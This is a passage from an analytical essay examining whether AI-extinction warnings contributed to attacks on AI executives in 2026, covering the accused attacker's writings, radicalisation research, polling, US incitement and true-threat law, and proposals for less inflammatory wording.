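Most of this evidence is private and concerns timing. Messages, medical records and relatives' testimony could show when a man's fear of AI began and when he first thought of hurting anyone, but newspapers rarely have such material before a trial. One person can also fit several rows, for instance if an illness makes him easier to persuade.

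### The accused man

The writings attributed to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the April attack, are the strongest evidence that a warning persuaded anyone. If he wrote them all, they show him reasoning from the threat of extinction to violence. He published six long posts on Substack between January and March 2026, according to The Decoder. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he compared the arrival of advanced AI to a stronger civilisation conquering a weaker one. He asked whether people should "lay back and allow this thing to unfold", and praised the archetype of the warrior, who is willing both to die and to kill for his ideas. The document that police say they found on him has similar themes. Heath (2026) describes its last part as a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

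He also blamed "a few insecure men at the top", and elsewhere called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with the lives of his readers' children. PauseAI and MIRI do not usually talk this way. *AI populism's warning shots*, a newsletter essay on the attack, links such language to the anti-elite and nihilistic mood of recent American politics, which it argues is turning into anger at AI. The essay acknowledges that his motives are unknown, but insults like these are also common in criticism of bankers and politicians, and a person can write them without holding any theory of machine intelligence.

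Moreno-Gama may also have found his model for the attack outside the movement. Lubrano (2026) reports in *A Silent Escalation* that he was said to have been inspired by Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Months before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama reportedly spoke in a podcast interview of "Luigi'ing" company chiefs. On Discord he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war in the *Dune* novels in which humans destroy thinking machines.

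He joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and some eight months before Thompson's death, so on the public record his interest in the danger of AI came before the killing he reportedly admired. This is some evidence against the idea that he was looking for someone to attack and settled on AI. The warnings may have made him afraid, and Mangione's case may have given him the idea that killing an executive was a way to respond. But the public record begins when he was about 18, and nobody has reported what he thought about violence before then.

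His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press (2026). If he was well when he wrote the posts of January to March, they are good evidence of how he came to his views, but if the psychosis she has described had already begun, they may only show which ideas his illness drew on. Psychosis and belief could also both have played a part, because people who develop delusions build them from ideas they have met. A jury may one day hear medical evidence of when his illness began. Until then, the most natural reading of his words is that he was persuaded, but a man's own explanation of his conduct is not a reliable guide to its causes, even when he is well.

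### Kirchner

Sam Kirchner's fear of AI clearly came long before any reported violence. He told an interviewer that extinction was "the primary emotional thing driving us", meaning that they wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. Techdirt quotes him as saying on a podcast in October 2024 that he was "willing to DIE for this". He had given up a good deal for the cause, and spent four months in a homeless shelter after moving to San Francisco.

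Yet at that time, although he accused OpenAI's executives of the attempted murder of eight billion people, he wanted a prosecutor to charge them with it in court. As far as anyone has reported, he kept to blockades and trials for about another year.

It is harder to say what changed in November 2025. He reportedly said that nonviolence was over for him, which fits despair about the cause. But he reportedly said this the day after the alleged assault, when he was already quarrelling with his group's new leadership. A man losing his place in an organisation he had founded might have behaved the same way whatever its cause. Since nobody has connected him with an attack on an AI company, his case is better evidence that a believer was in crisis than that his belief led to an attack.

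### Rhetoric, extremism or grievance

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, attributes both cases to apocalyptic rhetoric. She thinks that believing the end is imminent wears people down until they can no longer cope with anything else, and that some then start "playing with the idea of killing AI developers". Her explanation combines despair with persuasion. She deserves some credit for raising the concern early. In December 2024, almost a year before OpenAI locked down its offices, she asked publicly whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs to scientists and executives for 17 years because he wanted to bring down industrial society.

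Her evidence, though, consists mainly of people who became violent or seemed about to. To show that the rhetoric was the cause, she would also need to look at people who heard it and did not become violent. Thousands have heard the same message and gone no further than peaceful protest. The Institute for Family Studies' *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* (2026) observes that more than twenty years of such warnings had produced think tanks and not militant cells, though it says this might be changing. John Sherman, the podcaster who made an emotional documentary about Stop AI, publicly begged Kirchner not to hurt anyone.

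She also quotes a City Journal description of the typical recruit, a disaffected young person in "a community that keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". The description fits Kirchner well but not Moreno-Gama, whose known contact with the community averaged fewer than two messages a month.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and come to think that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites as examples Islamic State and white supremacists who hope to hasten the collapse of society. Unlike most critics, she includes the AI industry among those spreading this fear of an apocalypse, and quotes Altman and Elon Musk.

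The theory looks weaker in light of a 2022 poll that Abrams cites, in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, almost all of whom live ordinary lives. Abrams could answer that a religious apocalypse is in God's hands, so attacking someone would not prevent it, whereas a few hundred well-known people are building AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend on the belief that particular people are causing a catastrophe and could be stopped, rather than on the expectation of catastrophe alone. Her AI examples are also uneven. She says that Ziz LaSota embraced violence to stop AI, but none of the people the Zizians are accused of killing worked on it.

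Mauro Lubrano studies anti-technology extremism, which he defines by its goal of eradicating technology, and traces it through anarchist, ecological and fascist groups over several decades. He sees the attack on Altman's home as another step in a slow escalation that had gone largely unnoticed because earlier victims were less famous. Other people have come to see technology as dangerous without PauseAI's warnings. At around the same time as the attack, police in Rome arrested a man accused of planning terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski, and earlier in 2026 a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin, leaving thousands of people without electricity.

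Lubrano says that groups calling for transparency and regulation should not be confused with these extremists. He lists loss of control and existential risk among the concerns that lawful groups raise, and warns that treating such groups as a security threat would help the most radical factions. He had told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the groups. His distinction is clearly correct as a description of the organisations. PauseAI, for example, wants to halt the most advanced AI but does not oppose technology in general.

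But Weiss-Blatt's claim is about listeners, and a listener who belongs to neither camp can be persuaded of the danger by a group that wants a treaty, then adopt the methods of one that wants to destroy machines. Lubrano's distinction helps police decide whom to leave alone, but it does not show that a lawful group's warnings have no effect on anyone. His claim of an escalation is also hard to check because, by his own account, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases often list such attacks under other headings.

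Other scholars of terrorism treat grievance as central. They argue that people turn to violence when they feel a serious harm and believe they have no lawful way to seek redress. AI has produced many possible grievances, from lost jobs to algorithmic decisions that nobody will answer for. Fear of extinction is unusual among them because the harm lies entirely in the future, so its power to mobilise people depends on whether the threat sounds credible and whether institutions seem able to stop it. Campaigners, company chiefs and scientists have all made the threat sound credible, and many of them also say that regulation is failing. An attacker need only go further by concluding that regulation can't succeed in time and that he must therefore act himself.

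"A Eulogy for Man" blames the men at the top for racing ahead, then says "that choice has already been made for us", a line that fits this account closely. Its writer seems to have thought lawful means could no longer work. But PauseAI knows of no campaign that he joined, so he had hardly tried them.

Proponents of the grievance theory concede that hundreds of millions of people have some complaint about AI, yet only a handful have attacked anyone. They reply that grievance is a necessary condition for violence and that something else must explain why so few aggrieved people act. This makes the theory harder to refute but less informative. Opposition to data centres shows how widespread grievances are. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 American states by the end of 2025, driven by stories about bills, noise and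 polluted water. Extinction plays little part in their complaints, yet the Indianapolis shooting suggests that anger about AI can lead to violence without warnings of extinction.

If the danger is that campaigners cannot get a hearing, governments should regulate AI credibly, make companies answerable for harm and talk to critics early, which is nearly the opposite of what Weiss-Blatt advises. Dieter Rucht, a German sociologist who compared movements against nuclear power, found that governments which made early concessions tended to avoid the worst escalation, while repression radicalised protesters. Telling campaigners to be quiet, or monitoring them as suspected extremists, could confirm the belief that nobody in power will listen. Regulating and consulting in this way can, however, look like rewarding violence. A government can reduce that problem by dealing with people who lobbied lawfully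 before any attack, and by conceding no more after an attack than their arguments justify.

### Why radical opinions rarely become radical acts

These positions differ over what makes people fear or hate AI companies, but most people who fear or hate them never attack anyone. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, two psychologists who study terrorism, published a model in *American Psychologist* in 2017 that treats radical opinion and radical action separately, with a pyramid for each.

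In the pyramid of opinion, people who don't care about a cause form the base. Above them are sympathisers, who agree with it, then people who think violence for it is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to commit violence. In the pyramid of action, people who do nothing form the base. Above them are activists who stay within the law, then radicals who break it, and at the top terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels, so neither pyramid is meant as a staircase, and a rise in one need not bring a rise in the other. Some people join a violent group because a friend or brother belongs to it, and adopt its ideology later.

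Reichstadter shows how far apart opinion and action can be. His remark about bullets puts at least his language high in the pyramid of opinion. He has repeatedly broken the law by blocking doors, but his most extreme reported protest was a 30-day hunger strike.

McCauley and Moskalenko drew on surveys of Muslims in Western countries, where far more people said suicide bombing could be justified than ever took part in a plot. They estimated that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. Fighting radical ideas is therefore an inefficient way to prevent attacks, since nearly all the effort goes to people who would never have hurt anyone. But the spread of those ideas can still matter, because even if only one believer in a million acts, ten times as many believers could mean ten times as many attacks.

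Earlier work by the same researchers described two profiles of people who attack alone. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker is isolated, has a grievance and suffers from a psychological disorder. The "caring-compelled" attacker feels other people's suffering so strongly that he believes he must act. Ward's account of Moreno-Gama resembles the first profile, and what Kirchner said about his sister resembles the second. The profiles come from a small number of cases, and many peaceful people would match one or the other, so neither helps to identify an attacker in advance. They are more useful as a reminder that the same warning can reach very different people.

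### Experiments on violent language

Experiments can isolate the effect of language better than case histories can, because the researcher decides at random who hears which words. Nathan Kalmoe, an American political scientist, did the best-known work of this kind. He was testing violent metaphors in 2010, before the shooting of Representative Gabrielle Giffords in January 2011 set off an argument about heated political speech, and he published the results in 2014 as *Fueling the Fire*. Participants saw nearly identical political messages, some with mildly violent metaphors, such as promising to "fight" for people, and others with peaceful words instead. They then answered questions about whether violence against political leaders or government was ever acceptable. Kalmoe also measured trait aggression, a person's lasting tendency to get angry and hit out.

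The metaphors raised support for political violence only among people with aggressive personalities. If extinction warnings work the same way, a survey that looked only at the average listener would miss the effect. The result also makes it harder to separate persuading people to support violence from attracting people already prone to it, because the words had an effect, but only on people who were already aggressive.

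The finding applies to AI only with caveats. "Fight" is a metaphor, while "AI may kill everyone" is a literal prediction with no instruction to act. Kalmoe also measured what people said in a survey a few minutes later, and the two-pyramid model gives good reason to doubt that such answers predict attacks.

Two other studies examine beliefs closer to those at issue, although neither is about AI or human extinction. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) surveyed German students protesting against tuition fees and Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought their group could achieve its aims by acting together were more willing to join ordinary protests. Those who doubted this, or who felt contempt for their opponents, tended to be more open to extreme action, while anger was mostly linked to lawful protest. The finding about doubt supports the despair route, and the one about contempt supports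 the blame route. The study also suggests that a warning might do less harm if people who heard it also learned of something effective they could do.

Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill (2020) questioned 1,502 people in Germany about conspiracy theories, which also involve a grave threat and hidden culprits. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies said they were more willing to use political violence. The link was much weaker among those with good self-control and a firm belief in obeying the law. Like Tausch's study, this was a survey rather than an experiment, so the link may simply reflect that people drawn to violence like conspiracy theories.

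It would not be hard to test directly whether warnings increase support for violence. Researchers could measure participants' aggression, then give one group a plain statement of the risk, a second the same statement with named executives, a third a version that says there is no time left, and a fourth an unrelated article. Afterwards they would measure support for violence and willingness to sign a petition. Comparing the groups could separate the effects of persuasion, blame and despair on people's opinions, though not necessarily on their behaviour. Researchers might well find that warnings mostly make people more willing to sign a petition.

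### What surveys find about violence against technology leaders

The closest thing to a poll on attacking AI leaders is a survey of 1,264 US residents published in 2025 by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism. Gript, an Irish news site, reports that 31% of respondents called murdering Elon Musk at least somewhat justified, and 38% said the same of President Trump. Musk runs an AI company, but at the time he was better known for cutting federal agencies on Trump's behalf, and the similar figure for Trump suggests that respondents were thinking about politics. Musk has also called AI an existential risk himself, so hostility toward him did not necessarily come from fear of AI.

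Taken literally, 31% means that about 80 million American adults saw some justification for killing him, yet hardly any of them have tried. Part of the gap exists because people don't always act on their opinions, and part may come from the way polls work. If one respondent in ten clicked at random without reading, and three of the four answers counted as some degree of approval, those respondents alone would add 7.5 percentage points. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey in which Ryan Kennedy used AI to probe people's answers and found that far fewer endorsed violence than recent polls had indicated. Kennedy's *Support for Violence in the U.S* sets out the design of a preliminary survey of this kind, in which 502 respondents also answered two standard questions from a YouGov poll.

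In Gallup's survey of over 20,000 US adults, age was the strongest predictor of attitudes to political violence, and people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to say it was sometimes acceptable. Men and heavy users of social media were also more likely to say so. The Harvard Youth Poll (2025) found that 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of five listed circumstances, most often when a government violates people's rights, but only 10% accepted it in three or more. The pollsters linked these attitudes to emotional and economic strain far more than to political identity.

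A week after the killing of Thompson, the chief executive of a health insurer, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 thought the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. Approval of killing a chief executive was therefore common among young Americans before anyone attacked an AI company, and it had nothing to do with extinction. This makes it harder to blame warnings of extinction for the attitude, though they could still help direct it at the AI industry.

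In a PRRI (2026) survey, 53% of Americans, including 46% of Republicans, said that harsh and violent political language contributes a lot to violence in society. The same share of Americans said this about easy access to guns. These opinions are little evidence of what actually causes violence, but they help explain why campaigners come under suspicion so quickly after an attack.

### Stochastic terrorism

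Some critics use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes violence more likely without calling for it. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. An anonymous blogger popularised the term in 2011, defining it as the use of mass communication to stir up lone attackers whose acts are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". The speaker repeatedly tells a very large audience that a person or group is a monstrous threat. He can't know which listener will act, or when, but with millions listening, one probably will eventually, and he can then truthfully say that he never asked for it.

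Speech to a large audience could plausibly make an attack likely even if nobody can predict who will commit it, just as a company that sells a slightly faulty heater to a million homes can expect fires without knowing where. But people usually apply the term "stochastic terrorism" after an attack. They can treat an attack as confirmation of the theory, and if none happens, they can say the unknown listener has not acted yet. The theory is therefore unfalsifiable and gives no way to tell dangerous speech from speech that happened to come before a crime.

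Altman's reaction shows how easily people link violence to something published. Before anyone knew who had thrown the Molotov cocktail, he linked it to a recent critical magazine profile, which he called "incendiary", and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later withdrew the word "incendiary". When the accused man's writings came to light, people blamed extinction warnings instead. They would presumably have blamed something else if police had found a different grievance, such as a complaint about electricity bills.

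Supporters of the theory of stochastic terrorism could make it testable by specifying in advance which speech counts, how much it should raise the number of attacks, over what period and compared with what. For extinction warnings, they would also have to specify whose warnings count, since Altman and Musk have told far larger audiences than Stop AI has that AI could end in catastrophe. Stochastic terrorism also usually involves vilifying a target, which a forecast about a technology doesn't do unless someone adds the names of people to blame.

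### Why a count of attacks could not settle it

Even a well-stated version of the claim would be hard to test, because attacks are so rare. Suppose there would be an average of one attack a year on AI companies without extinction warnings, and the warnings double this to two. That increase would deserve a serious response. But if the attacks are independent of one another, the number in any single year varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. For an average of *m* attacks a year, the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m).

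If warnings have no effect and attacks average one a year, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 26%. If warnings double the average to two, that chance rises to about 59%, which still leaves a 41% chance of one attack or none. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, and then saw a year with two or more attacks, should raise their confidence that warnings double the danger only from 50% to about 69%.

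More years of data would help, but a researcher would need around ten to have a good chance of detecting a doubling while keeping the risk of a false alarm to about 5%. One attack can also inspire imitators, and the resulting clusters make chance variation larger than the formula allows. AI would change over those ten years too. Layoffs, data centres and the fame of the people running the companies would increase along with the warnings, so if attacks rose, a researcher could not tell from the count alone which of these changes was responsible.

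An effect of this size would be tiny for each listener. If 50 million people took the warnings seriously, one extra attack a year would mean that the warnings had moved one in 50 million of them to violence. No experiment could detect that, so researchers measure opinions instead. Almost every campaigner could therefore be right that nobody he knows has become more violent, even if critics are right that the warnings lead to some violence.

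Threats are more promising to study than attacks because there are many more of them. If warnings doubled credible threats against AI staff from 50 a year to 100, one year of data would be enough to show that the increase was not chance. Companies would have to record threats the same way throughout, since people report more of them once they are frightened. Someone would also have to read each threat to see whether the writer feared extinction, had lost a job, or just disliked the recipient.

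## How to word a warning: incitement law and proposed limits on rhetoric

Campaigners who warn of extinction have to choose their words without knowing how much violence, if any, the warnings cause. American law leaves the wording nearly all to them, because the First Amendment protects political speech, including much speech in favour of violence. The exceptions that matter most to AI campaigners are incitement and true threats.

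### What counts as incitement

The modern test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, invited a television reporter to film a rally at a farm in Ohio, where hooded men, some armed, burned a cross. He told them that if the government went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

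The justices overturned the conviction and struck down the law. They held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. "Directed to" means that the speaker must intend the crime, so it is not enough that he should have foreseen it. What he urges must be unlawful, so calling for a legal march is not incitement, even if the crowd is angry. The lawbreaking must also be imminent. In 1973, the Court relied on that requirement to protect an antiwar demonstrator who had said, while police were clearing a street, that the crowd would take it later. Finally, the speech must be likely to produce the crime, so a man who urges a few bored passers-by to riot has not committed incitement, even if he wants a riot.

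The justices wrote mostly about the faults of the Ohio law and did not explain which requirement Brandenburg's speech did not meet. He had set no date for the revenge and had called it only a possibility, so the speech probably failed more than one. They also distinguished "the mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally necessary from "preparing a group for violent action". So even an essay arguing that the danger of extinction justifies killing would usually be lawful. When Sriram Krishnan of the White House wrote that "doomers" had helped to "incite" the attack on Sam Altman's home, he was not using the word in this legal sense, unless he thought they had intended the attack.

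### What counts as a threat

A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to "commit an act of unlawful violence". The leading case on what a prosecutor must prove is the US Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances.

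Colorado convicted Billy Counterman by showing that a reasonable person would have found his messages threatening. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because people who fear that a jury might misread them will also avoid saying lawful things. A prosecutor must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. Jokes and exaggeration do not count as threats, and the Court gave the example "I am going to kill you for showing up late".

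Incitement requires more than recklessness because, as the justices explained, it is often very close to ordinary political protest. A campaigner is not guilty of incitement for ignoring the risk that a listener will attack somebody, but may be guilty of a crime for ignoring the risk that an executive will read a message as a threat. Many other democracies punish more speech than the United States does, which matters to groups such as PauseAI that have chapters in several countries.

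### Four sentences under the law

| Sentence | Incitement? | True threat? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone" | No, it asks nobody to break the law | No | Sending it repeatedly to one engineer, with remarks about where he has been seen |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | No, it is a prediction | No, the killer it describes is a machine | The same |
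| "This executive is a mass murderer" | Not by itself | Not by itself | Shouting it to a furious crowd at his door in order to start an attack |
| "Attack this company's offices" | Only if the speaker intends an attack at once and is likely to get one | Only if it conveys that he means to take part | Who hears it, and when |

If the executive in the third sentence sued for defamation, he would have to prove, as a public figure, that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A court would probably reject the claim before considering that question, because listeners know that the deaths have not happened and would take "mass murderer" as a furious opinion about the risks he is taking. Accusing him of arranging a particular killing would be a claim of fact and would carry a much greater legal risk.

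Posting the fourth sentence online for strangers to read, with no time or occasion in mind, may well be legal, though asking a particular person to commit a particular crime is solicitation, which other laws punish. Guido Reichstadter's remark that many AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head" set no time and gave nobody an instruction, so it was probably not incitement. Stop AI nevertheless cited its founders' "provocative statements regarding violence" when it explained why it had removed them. Like most organisations that want legislators to listen, it needs a stricter standard than the criminal law provides.

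### Mowshowitz's phrases to drop and keep

The most specific proposal for such a standard comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction. After the April attack, he listed things that campaigners should stop saying even if they believe them to be accurate:

- calling people "murderers" or "evil", and above all "mass murderer" or "child murderer";
- "what did you expect", in its various forms;
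- that the AI companies "brought this on themselves";
- that such violence is the "inevitable result" of the companies "not being stopped".

He makes an exception for people who are legally murderers. He also avoids "traitor", though he finds that word more complicated. He asks campaigners to stop accusing opponents of bad faith without very good evidence. In his experience, people who say they fear extinction mean it, and so do most people who say they don't.

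Mowshowitz gives equal attention to what people should keep saying, provided they believe it. They may call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, or give a probability of extinction. They may also say flatly that one thing will lead to another if they think the chance is very high, for example above 90%. By that standard, Yudkowsky can say "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", but somebody who puts the danger at 20% should say 20%. Mowshowitz sums up the principle as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect." The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book states what would happen, whereas calling anyone who tries to build such a mind a mass murderer judges particular people, and a listener may conclude that they deserve punishment.

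The principle does not explain the whole list. "This violence is the inevitable result of the companies not being stopped" is a statement of cause and effect, but it is still a terrible thing to say after an attack because it treats the attacker's choice as a natural event and makes the victim responsible for it. A separate rule, never to present violence as expected or deserved, would cover the last three items better and would also apply to critics of the movement. Krishnan's claim that the attack was "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis also presents violence as following from that thesis, including to people who believe it.

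One of the phrases on the list to keep is doubtful. Mowshowitz would let people call Mythos a "weapon of mass destruction". Mythos is the Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed governments that month. People can use the phrase without blaming anyone, so it satisfies his principle. But countries have gone to war to destroy such weapons, and a frightened reader could take the phrase as a reason to destroy Mythos. Mowshowitz says he could be persuaded that he is wrong about particular phrases, and this may be the one he has most reason to reconsider.

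A harder objection is that politics needs moral judgement. If an executive says his product might kill everyone and builds it anyway, people are entitled to call that wrong, and a movement that could never say so would leave out part of its case. Campaigners can still condemn the decision without condemning him. "No company should be allowed to take this risk, and Congress should forbid it" is a severe moral criticism, and it gives an angry listener something lawful to demand, whereas calling the executive a child murderer suggests no remedy except perhaps violence.

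Andy Masley, who blogs about AI, gave similar advice. According to Mowshowitz, he called for caution in describing particular people and compared this to how people talk about abortion. The comparison fits because someone can believe that abortion is killing without calling a named doctor a killer. Describing individuals requires more care than describing probabilities or trends because a listener could find and attack the person described.

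### Dangerous speech as a check

Unlike Mowshowitz, who wrote as a participant in the argument over AI, Susan Benesch, an American scholar of speech and violence, developed her framework from the rhetoric that political leaders in many countries had used before outbreaks of mass violence. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, defines dangerous speech as any expression, in words or images, that makes an audience more likely to attack people in another group or to approve of such attacks. The definition is based on risk because, according to the project's practical guide, it is usually impossible to prove that speech caused a violent act, and calling speech dangerous is "an educated guess".

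To make that guess, an analyst looks at the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary. An anonymous leaflet, for example, can be dangerous even though nobody knows who wrote it. The analyst then places the speech on a scale from slightly to very dangerous.

Inflammatory messages often describe people as less than human, or make violence against them look like self-defence by accusing them of planning to attack the audience. Fear can therefore be as dangerous as hatred. The speaker's intentions don't change the risk. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack, but a true message can frighten people just as effectively. The framework's treatment of intent is almost the opposite of the *Brandenburg* test, under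 which speech is incitement only if the speaker intends a crime.

The 20% estimate is frightening but contains no accusation against any group, so it falls outside the definition. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" comes slightly closer to meeting it, because listeners know roughly who "anyone" is, and the Dangerous Speech Project counts people in a particular occupation as a possible target group. "This executive is a mass murderer" is aimed at one man, and speech about individuals usually falls outside the framework too. But the project makes an exception for someone who symbolises a group, as the financier George Soros does for many antisemites. Altman symbolises the AI industry for some of its enemies. A direct call to attack is inflammatory by any standard.

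So far the framework supports Mowshowitz's distinction between a forecast and an accusation. But it also suggests that a list of phrases is too crude, since the Dangerous Speech Project says "the very same words can be highly inflammatory, or benign". Calling someone a "mass murderer" is probably harmless in a philosophy seminar. It is much worse if the most admired person in a protest group does it on a forum full of anxious teenagers a week after an attack, because the speaker, medium, audience and timing all add to the danger. An organisation could keep Mowshowitz's list as a default and ask for extra care from its leaders, on its forums and in the weeks after any attack.

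The framework was made for societies in which many people are ready to excuse violence. It is less useful for judging the risk of an attack on an AI company, which needs only one person, whose susceptibility nobody may have noticed. It is more useful for judging how many people would approve. Of the reactions to the April attack, Mowshowitz was most frightened by an Instagram comments section where ordinary people with no apparent interest in extinction risk cheered it on. Campaigners who call an executive a murderer are also speaking to those people.

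### What Altman wrote about rhetoric

"Words have power too," Altman wrote in a blog post on the day of the attack, as reported in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The New Yorker had just published a long critical profile of him. Someone had warned him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed the warning aside, but now he was angry and taking it more seriously. He ended by asking for less heated rhetoric and "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

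Altman withdrew the word "incendiary", which he had applied to the profile, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", according to The Decoder. The profile drew on conversations with more than 100 people, and some of its most critical details came from Altman himself. No reporting since has connected the profile with Moreno-Gama, and the posts about extinction attributed to him were online before it came out.

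### When company leaders give the same warning

Altman's request was also at odds with his own earlier rhetoric. In *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Platformer's Casey Newton quoted him as writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk had said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and in January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, could not see what calming the rhetoric would mean when the companies' leaders expected powerful AI within a few years. Newton argued that if the threat is as great as Altman said, people should be expected to panic, though not violently.

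Newton agreed with Altman that the democratic process should settle these questions, and thought that people who believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws would be much less likely to turn to violence. But he pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a Californian safety bill and backed one in Illinois that would limit its liability for serious harm. Asking critics to use the democratic process is reasonable, but few will be persuaded if they think the company is blocking it.

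The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama seem to have drawn on both campaigners and company chiefs. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, an opinion article by the former soldier Wes Martin, traces Moreno-Gama's beliefs partly to Yudkowsky, but also says he quoted Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". Martin says these quotations come from the manifesto, but also that the FBI has not released it, so he may mean Moreno-Gama's blog. Martin doesn't hold Amodei responsible, and if being quoted doesn't make a company chief responsible, it shouldn't make Yudkowsky responsible either.

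An even-handed limit on extinction warnings would therefore have to cover AI company executives, whose audiences are far larger than PauseAI's. Executives arguably reassure their listeners by promising to manage the danger, which could make their warnings less likely to drive anyone to despair. Their warnings could also be more infuriating, because they come from the people creating the risk.

### Demands to stop the warnings

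Some of the requests for restraint were mild. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. She did not name a side. Martin wanted campaigners to stop presenting every advance in AI as a possible extinction event, while accepting that the concerns deserve discussion. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann went much further. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, she wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to violence and that "it has to stop".

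Mowshowitz objected that she gave no argument about whether the idea was true. He quoted another writer, who said that people who take this position must believe either that no new technology could ever threaten human existence or that nobody would be allowed to say so if one did. Mowshowitz was more open to the milder claim that campaigners have a duty not to put things so plainly, and thought the two sides could bargain over some versions of it.

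Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that speech on important matters should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". Part of his argument was that Mythos could already have done as much harm as a hostile state if somebody had misused it, so the freedom to criticise AI and its makers had become correspondingly important. If nobody dared to discuss the danger of extinction, he argued, everyone might die without anyone having tried to prevent it.

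Yudkowsky also turned the complaint on critics who insist that belief in extinction logically requires violence, since that idea might itself move an unstable person to act. He did not demand their silence, writing that they too "have a right to say what they believe". This seems right, and it shows why Weissmann's demand is weak. Almost any serious claim about a deadly danger, whether it concerns war, vaccines or abortion, could move somebody to violence, so a rule against all such claims would rule out most political argument.

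Silence could also carry risks. The Dangerous Speech Project opposes censorship partly because people who cannot express a grievance peacefully may become more likely to use violence. Campaigners who stopped warning of extinction would also leave the subject to people with fewer scruples about how they discuss it.

But Yudkowsky's argument is a much better defence of the warning than of every way of wording it. A campaigner who gives up the phrase "mass murderer" can still say that AI may kill everyone, why he thinks so and what governments should do. He loses some emotional force and possibly some attention, whereas giving up the extinction warning would remove the reason for his campaign. So even weak evidence that insults encourage violence is enough reason to drop them, but a demand to drop the warning would need very strong evidence, which nobody has.

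### Whether anyone changed their language

The clearest change in tone after April was in how the industry talked about jobs. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job* describes Altman's softer line on unemployment, and The Next Web reported a wider reversal among AI bosses who had once warned of mass job losses. Both outlets were sceptical, since a reassuring message suits a company with products to sell. Neither article links the change to the attack.

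Neither the Future of Life Institute nor PauseAI promised in its April statement to word its warnings differently. PauseAI's later essay on respectful dialogue comes closest to Mowshowitz's standard, because it rejects personal attacks on ethical grounds. But the essay describes how the group says it already behaves, so it is poor evidence of a change. Stop AI had begun to reconsider its frightening message when it elected Matthew Hall as leader in October 2025, six months before the attack.

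Activists continued to warn of extinction, and the hunger striker Elliot Callender wanted Anthropic to do the same. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen called the company's headquarters "the location of the crime", a phrase that falls somewhere between Mowshowitz's two lists because it accuses the company of wrongdoing without singling out a person. To find out whether the groups have become more careful, someone would have to compare their posts and speeches from before and after April, counting how often they name individuals and noting what they call them.

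## How blame passes from an attacker to a movement

After an attack, a group can't control how other people describe its connection to the attacker. Somebody finds a link, such as a forum account or a shared slogan. People then cite the link to label the attacker a member, and the movement's opponents repeat the label. Officials, donors or employers may then act on it. In April 2026, all but the last of these steps happened within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home.

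### From a forum account to an "AI doomer"

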